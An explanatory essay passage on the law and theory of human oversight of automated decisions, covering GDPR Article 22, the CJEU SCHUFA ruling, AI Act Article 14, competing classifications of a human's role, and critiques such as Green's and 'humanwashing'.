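### From a French scandal to Article 22

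In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to link its records on every citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) describes how the law came to include a rule on automated decisions. The government's 1976 draft banned fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private companies.

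Under the final text in the French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court assessing someone's behaviour could not base its decision on a computer-generated profile of that person at all. An official or a company could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. Everyone also gained the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

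The legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States, but had no particular French system in mind. They feared that officials would escape responsibility by blaming the computer. They also accepted that human decisions could be wrong.

A 1995 directive required every EU member state to adopt a similar rule. While drafting it in 1992, the European Commission warned that human decision-makers might give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, "even expert systems", because it looked so objective. Psychologists tested this effect, called automation bias, in flight simulators a few years later. But the directive covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it did not clearly cover an official who made the decision but gave the computer's output too much weight.

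According to FPF (2022), a data privacy think tank, the rule was hardly enforced until the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. The European Parliament had wanted the new version to cover profiling that was "solely or predominantly" automated and to require a human assessment. The final compromise kept only "solely".

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable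 safeguards.

A lender can therefore comply by having an employee decide each application or, if an exception applies, by letting the program decide and having an employee review the cases in which the applicant objects. In the second arrangement, a refusal stands unless the applicant objects.

### When a score counts as the decision

The word "solely" lets organisations avoid the rule by putting a person between the computer and the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told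 her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

The judges checked three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. They held that a "decision" could include a credit score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

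The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would let companies avoid the GDPR's requirements. SCHUFA would then not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR guarantees about automated decisions, and the lender couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The ruling also settled a dispute over whether Article 22 applies only when somebody invokes it. Djeffal had noted that, if it did, companies might break the rule and hope that few people would complain. The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

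The ruling gives no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as "drawing strongly" on it. Frequent agreement with the score is also weak evidence that the lender relies on it. Suppose a bank's clerks refuse 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or the applications may be weak in other ways. To find out, the bank could give the same 100 files to other clerks with the scores raised. If those clerks refuse only 20, the low scores caused most of the original refusals, but if they refuse 90, the clerks are mostly judging the rest of the file. The judges did not need such a test because they relied on the German court's findings.

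The same reasoning matters when the clerk and the program belong to one company. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, advises that a purely formal confirmation does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the employee must actually intervene and have real authority to decide.

The rule may become looser. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are lawful. Under its proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

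### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions made without a person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) specifies what a person overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and much of law enforcement. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that both laws require companies to build in safeguards from the start and also make them answer for harm afterwards.

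Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Whoever does the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
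- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A separate article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Requiring authority partly addresses Woods's complaint about users who have responsibility without it.

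Being "aware" of automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list, since doctors who had taken a course on AI still followed errors deliberately inserted into a language model's output. An inspector can more easily check whether someone has the power to reverse an output than whether they are aware of the bias.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, a European rejected for a job by a program has to rely mainly on Article 22 and on ordinary discrimination and employment law.

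California has followed the older model. Its 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone followed Governor Gavin Newsom's October 2025 veto of a broader bill on automated decisions at work. A ban on AI-only decisions has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22. If a program recommends 50 dismissals and a manager signs all 50 in ten minutes, a person has taken part in every decision. European judges could apply the SCHUFA reasoning to such a manager, but it does not bind California courts.

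### Gates and switches

All these laws depend on knowing when a person's part in a decision is large enough to count. Baum and Laux distinguish two roles by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without her contribution, which they call "constitutive". She is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and she can prevent or change it, which they call "corrective". They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The boundary falls between approval and veto, levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

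The human's role depends on the process. In one example, a car asks the driver to confirm every lane change, which makes her role constitutive, and reroutes itself around traffic unless she objects, which makes her role corrective. In an emergency the car brakes by itself, too quickly for her to correct it, but somebody can adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux call such advance limits "anticipatory" oversight, stopping an output before it takes effect "synchronous" oversight, and reviewing records afterwards "asynchronous" oversight. Only synchronous oversight can change the current decision. They expect anticipatory oversight to matter most for software agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to check each step.

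### Counting the questions that matter

Chiodo and colleagues borrow their distinctions from the theory of computation, where an oracle machine is an imaginary program that can stop, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the person is the outside source. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and being able to halt the program doesn't count as an answer.

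In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions, so they can change the result only by stopping the program. In endpoint action, the person answers exactly one real question, and that answer is the output. In involved interaction, the person answers several, with no limit fixed in advance.

A route planner can work in all three ways. In the first, trivial monitoring, it offers the driver one route to accept or reject. In the second, endpoint action, it lists the fastest, most economical and most reliable routes and lets her choose. In the third, she tells it that she wants to visit her sister, and it asks when she needs to arrive and what she is bringing, then suggests the train.

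In this theory, a fixed set of questions is much the same as one large choice at the end, but the two are very different for a person. Someone can manage twenty yes-or-no questions, but the equivalent single choice would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this difference and combine their classification with a list of practical failures, such as tiredness, poor training and late warnings.

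The four families of design fit the two classifications roughly as follows.

| Family and example | Gate or switch? | Monitoring, endpoint or repeated exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive support: Westinghouse | gate; no plan until the managers choose | repeated exchange |
| Judgmental: PIP | analysts are gates, the commander is a switch | analysts fall between endpoint and repeated exchange; the commander monitors |
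| Judgmental: bootstrapped model | neither, for a new case | none |
| Expert: MYCIN | gate; the doctor supplies facts and prescribes | repeated exchange while it asks questions |
| Expert: XCON | switch; the configuration stands unless somebody objects | monitoring |
| Engaged: antibody critic | gate; the technologist makes the diagnosis | repeated exchange |

Classifying systems only by how many of a person's answers could change the result leaves out who decides what to ask. In MYCIN, many of the doctor's answers could change the result, so by this measure she was as involved as the managers at Westinghouse, even though the machine controlled the dialogue.

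The two schemes also disagree about how to classify the approval of a single proposal, such as a programming agent's request for permission to run a command. Baum and Laux call the user constitutive, because nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, because she can only stop the command. Both descriptions are correct, and a lawmaker needs both to see that the command won't run when she is away and that she can contribute little when she is there.

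### What the authors want from the law

Baum and Laux argue that a clerk who approves everything might satisfy the wording of Article 22. Article 14, however, requires effective oversight, so the overseer must be prepared to intervene. Baum and Laux conclude that legal oversight is always a corrective role, even when the same person also has a constitutive one. This fits most of Article 14, but the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is a gate. They say, though, that they aim to provide a useful classification, not to interpret the Act's terms.

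Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action and preferably involved interaction. With involved interaction, a credit-scoring program might prompt an employee to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what could substitute for a missing credit history, so that she could correct a bad assumption before it affected the score. They interpret SCHUFA as a case of trivial monitoring that looked like endpoint action, because the lender's employee looked only at the score. This interpretation goes further than the judgment, in which the court relied on how often banks refused people with low scores and did not examine what any employee had looked at.

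They also say that the more often the person and the program exchange information, the harder it is to tell whether the person or the program caused a mistake. A log helps because an investigator can rerun the program with one answer changed. But the log can't show how the person would have answered later questions after that change.

### Green's objection

Ben Green made the most influential case against such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that restricted fully automated decisions, stressed human discretion or required meaningful human input. All of them depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and he argued that the evidence contradicted this.

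Second, Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that often wrongly accuses people of fraud. An oversight rule lets the office point to a caseworker who reviews every accusation, when it might otherwise have to defend the program's accuracy and perhaps abandon the program. The office then starts using the program, the caseworker misses most of its mistakes, and the office and the vendor can both blame her. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green says such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

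The argument depends on what would happen without the rule. If the office would have bought the program anyway and let it make accusations alone, even a poor reviewer might catch a few errors. Green's review of policies cannot show how often an oversight rule leads an office to buy a program it would otherwise have rejected. The risk that the reviewer will be blamed is easier to document.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her, and did not warn the driver, an Uber employee, until 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Only the driver was held criminally liable. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position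 a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A compulsory human step can also cause harm by delaying a response. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in April 2019, the alarm did not call the fire brigade, because French practice was to have a person check first to avoid false callouts. The alarm message did not give the fire's exact location, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade. An automatic call that the guard could cancel, making him a switch rather than a gate, would have been safer, although it would have led to a few wasted journeys.

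### The case against the loop

Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" helps companies make empty promises. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Unlike a control loop, a decision system takes information from many places and doesn't normally send the result back to them. An applicant's bank, employer and credit agency all contribute information to a refusal, but the refusal goes only to the applicant.

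They accept the word "loop" for interactive machine learning, where a person's corrections do return to the program, but that loop is designed to improve the program, not to provide oversight. They also note that companies can have a legal motive for using the phrase "human in the loop". A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, giving companies a reason to mention a human without specifying what that person did.

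The criticism is right about a single decision, but less so about a long series. If a bank records which borrowers repay and adjusts its scoring each year, the results return to the system that produced them. Even then, the clerk who approves today's loan is outside this loop unless she learns how her earlier borrowers fared. A company has little need for the loop metaphor if it can answer the questions Wilson and colleagues suggest: whether the human takes part in training or in the decision itself, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

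### The case for well-specified oversight

Defenders of oversight rules agree that a person's signature does not by itself protect anyone. Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if she is systematically prepared, can consciously monitor the system and can intervene to substantially reduce its risks. They argue that such a person may protect people better than a clerk who has to approve every case, because the clerk is part of the process she is meant to check and may not be independent enough to question it.

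They recommend several layers of oversight for the same reason. One person may check individual decisions, another the overall pattern, and a third whether the organisation follows the law. A clerk who sees one refusal from a certain district has no reason to be suspicious, but a colleague who examines 5,000 applications may find that the program refuses people there twice as often as similar people elsewhere.

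Rights for the person affected add a different kind of protection, because the applicant often has information the machine lacks. OQ said that some of SCHUFA's entries about her were wrong. An employee looking at the same entries could hardly have known this unless OQ told them. Article 22's right to state one's case may therefore achieve more than a second look at the same file, provided that people know about the right and use it.

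Transparency is not always the best safeguard. Djeffal gives the example of a program that selects tax returns for inspection. Explaining its selections could show people how to evade it, so independent oversight may protect taxpayers better. He reads Article 22 as a duty to design each system around the rights it affects, so an organisation could not simply apply a standard list of safeguards.

Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, ask what options, information and time the person has, and what liability she bears. A regulator could put these details in writing. For example, a rule might require that a caseworker can see the evidence behind a fraud accusation, can request more, and has at least 20 minutes for each case.

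These are reasons to expect better oversight, but none of these authors tested them in an experiment. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". Green's proposal would partly fill this gap by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. An agency could produce some of that evidence by planting 50 known errors among 1,000 cases and counting how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct results they reject. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no pass mark for such a test.
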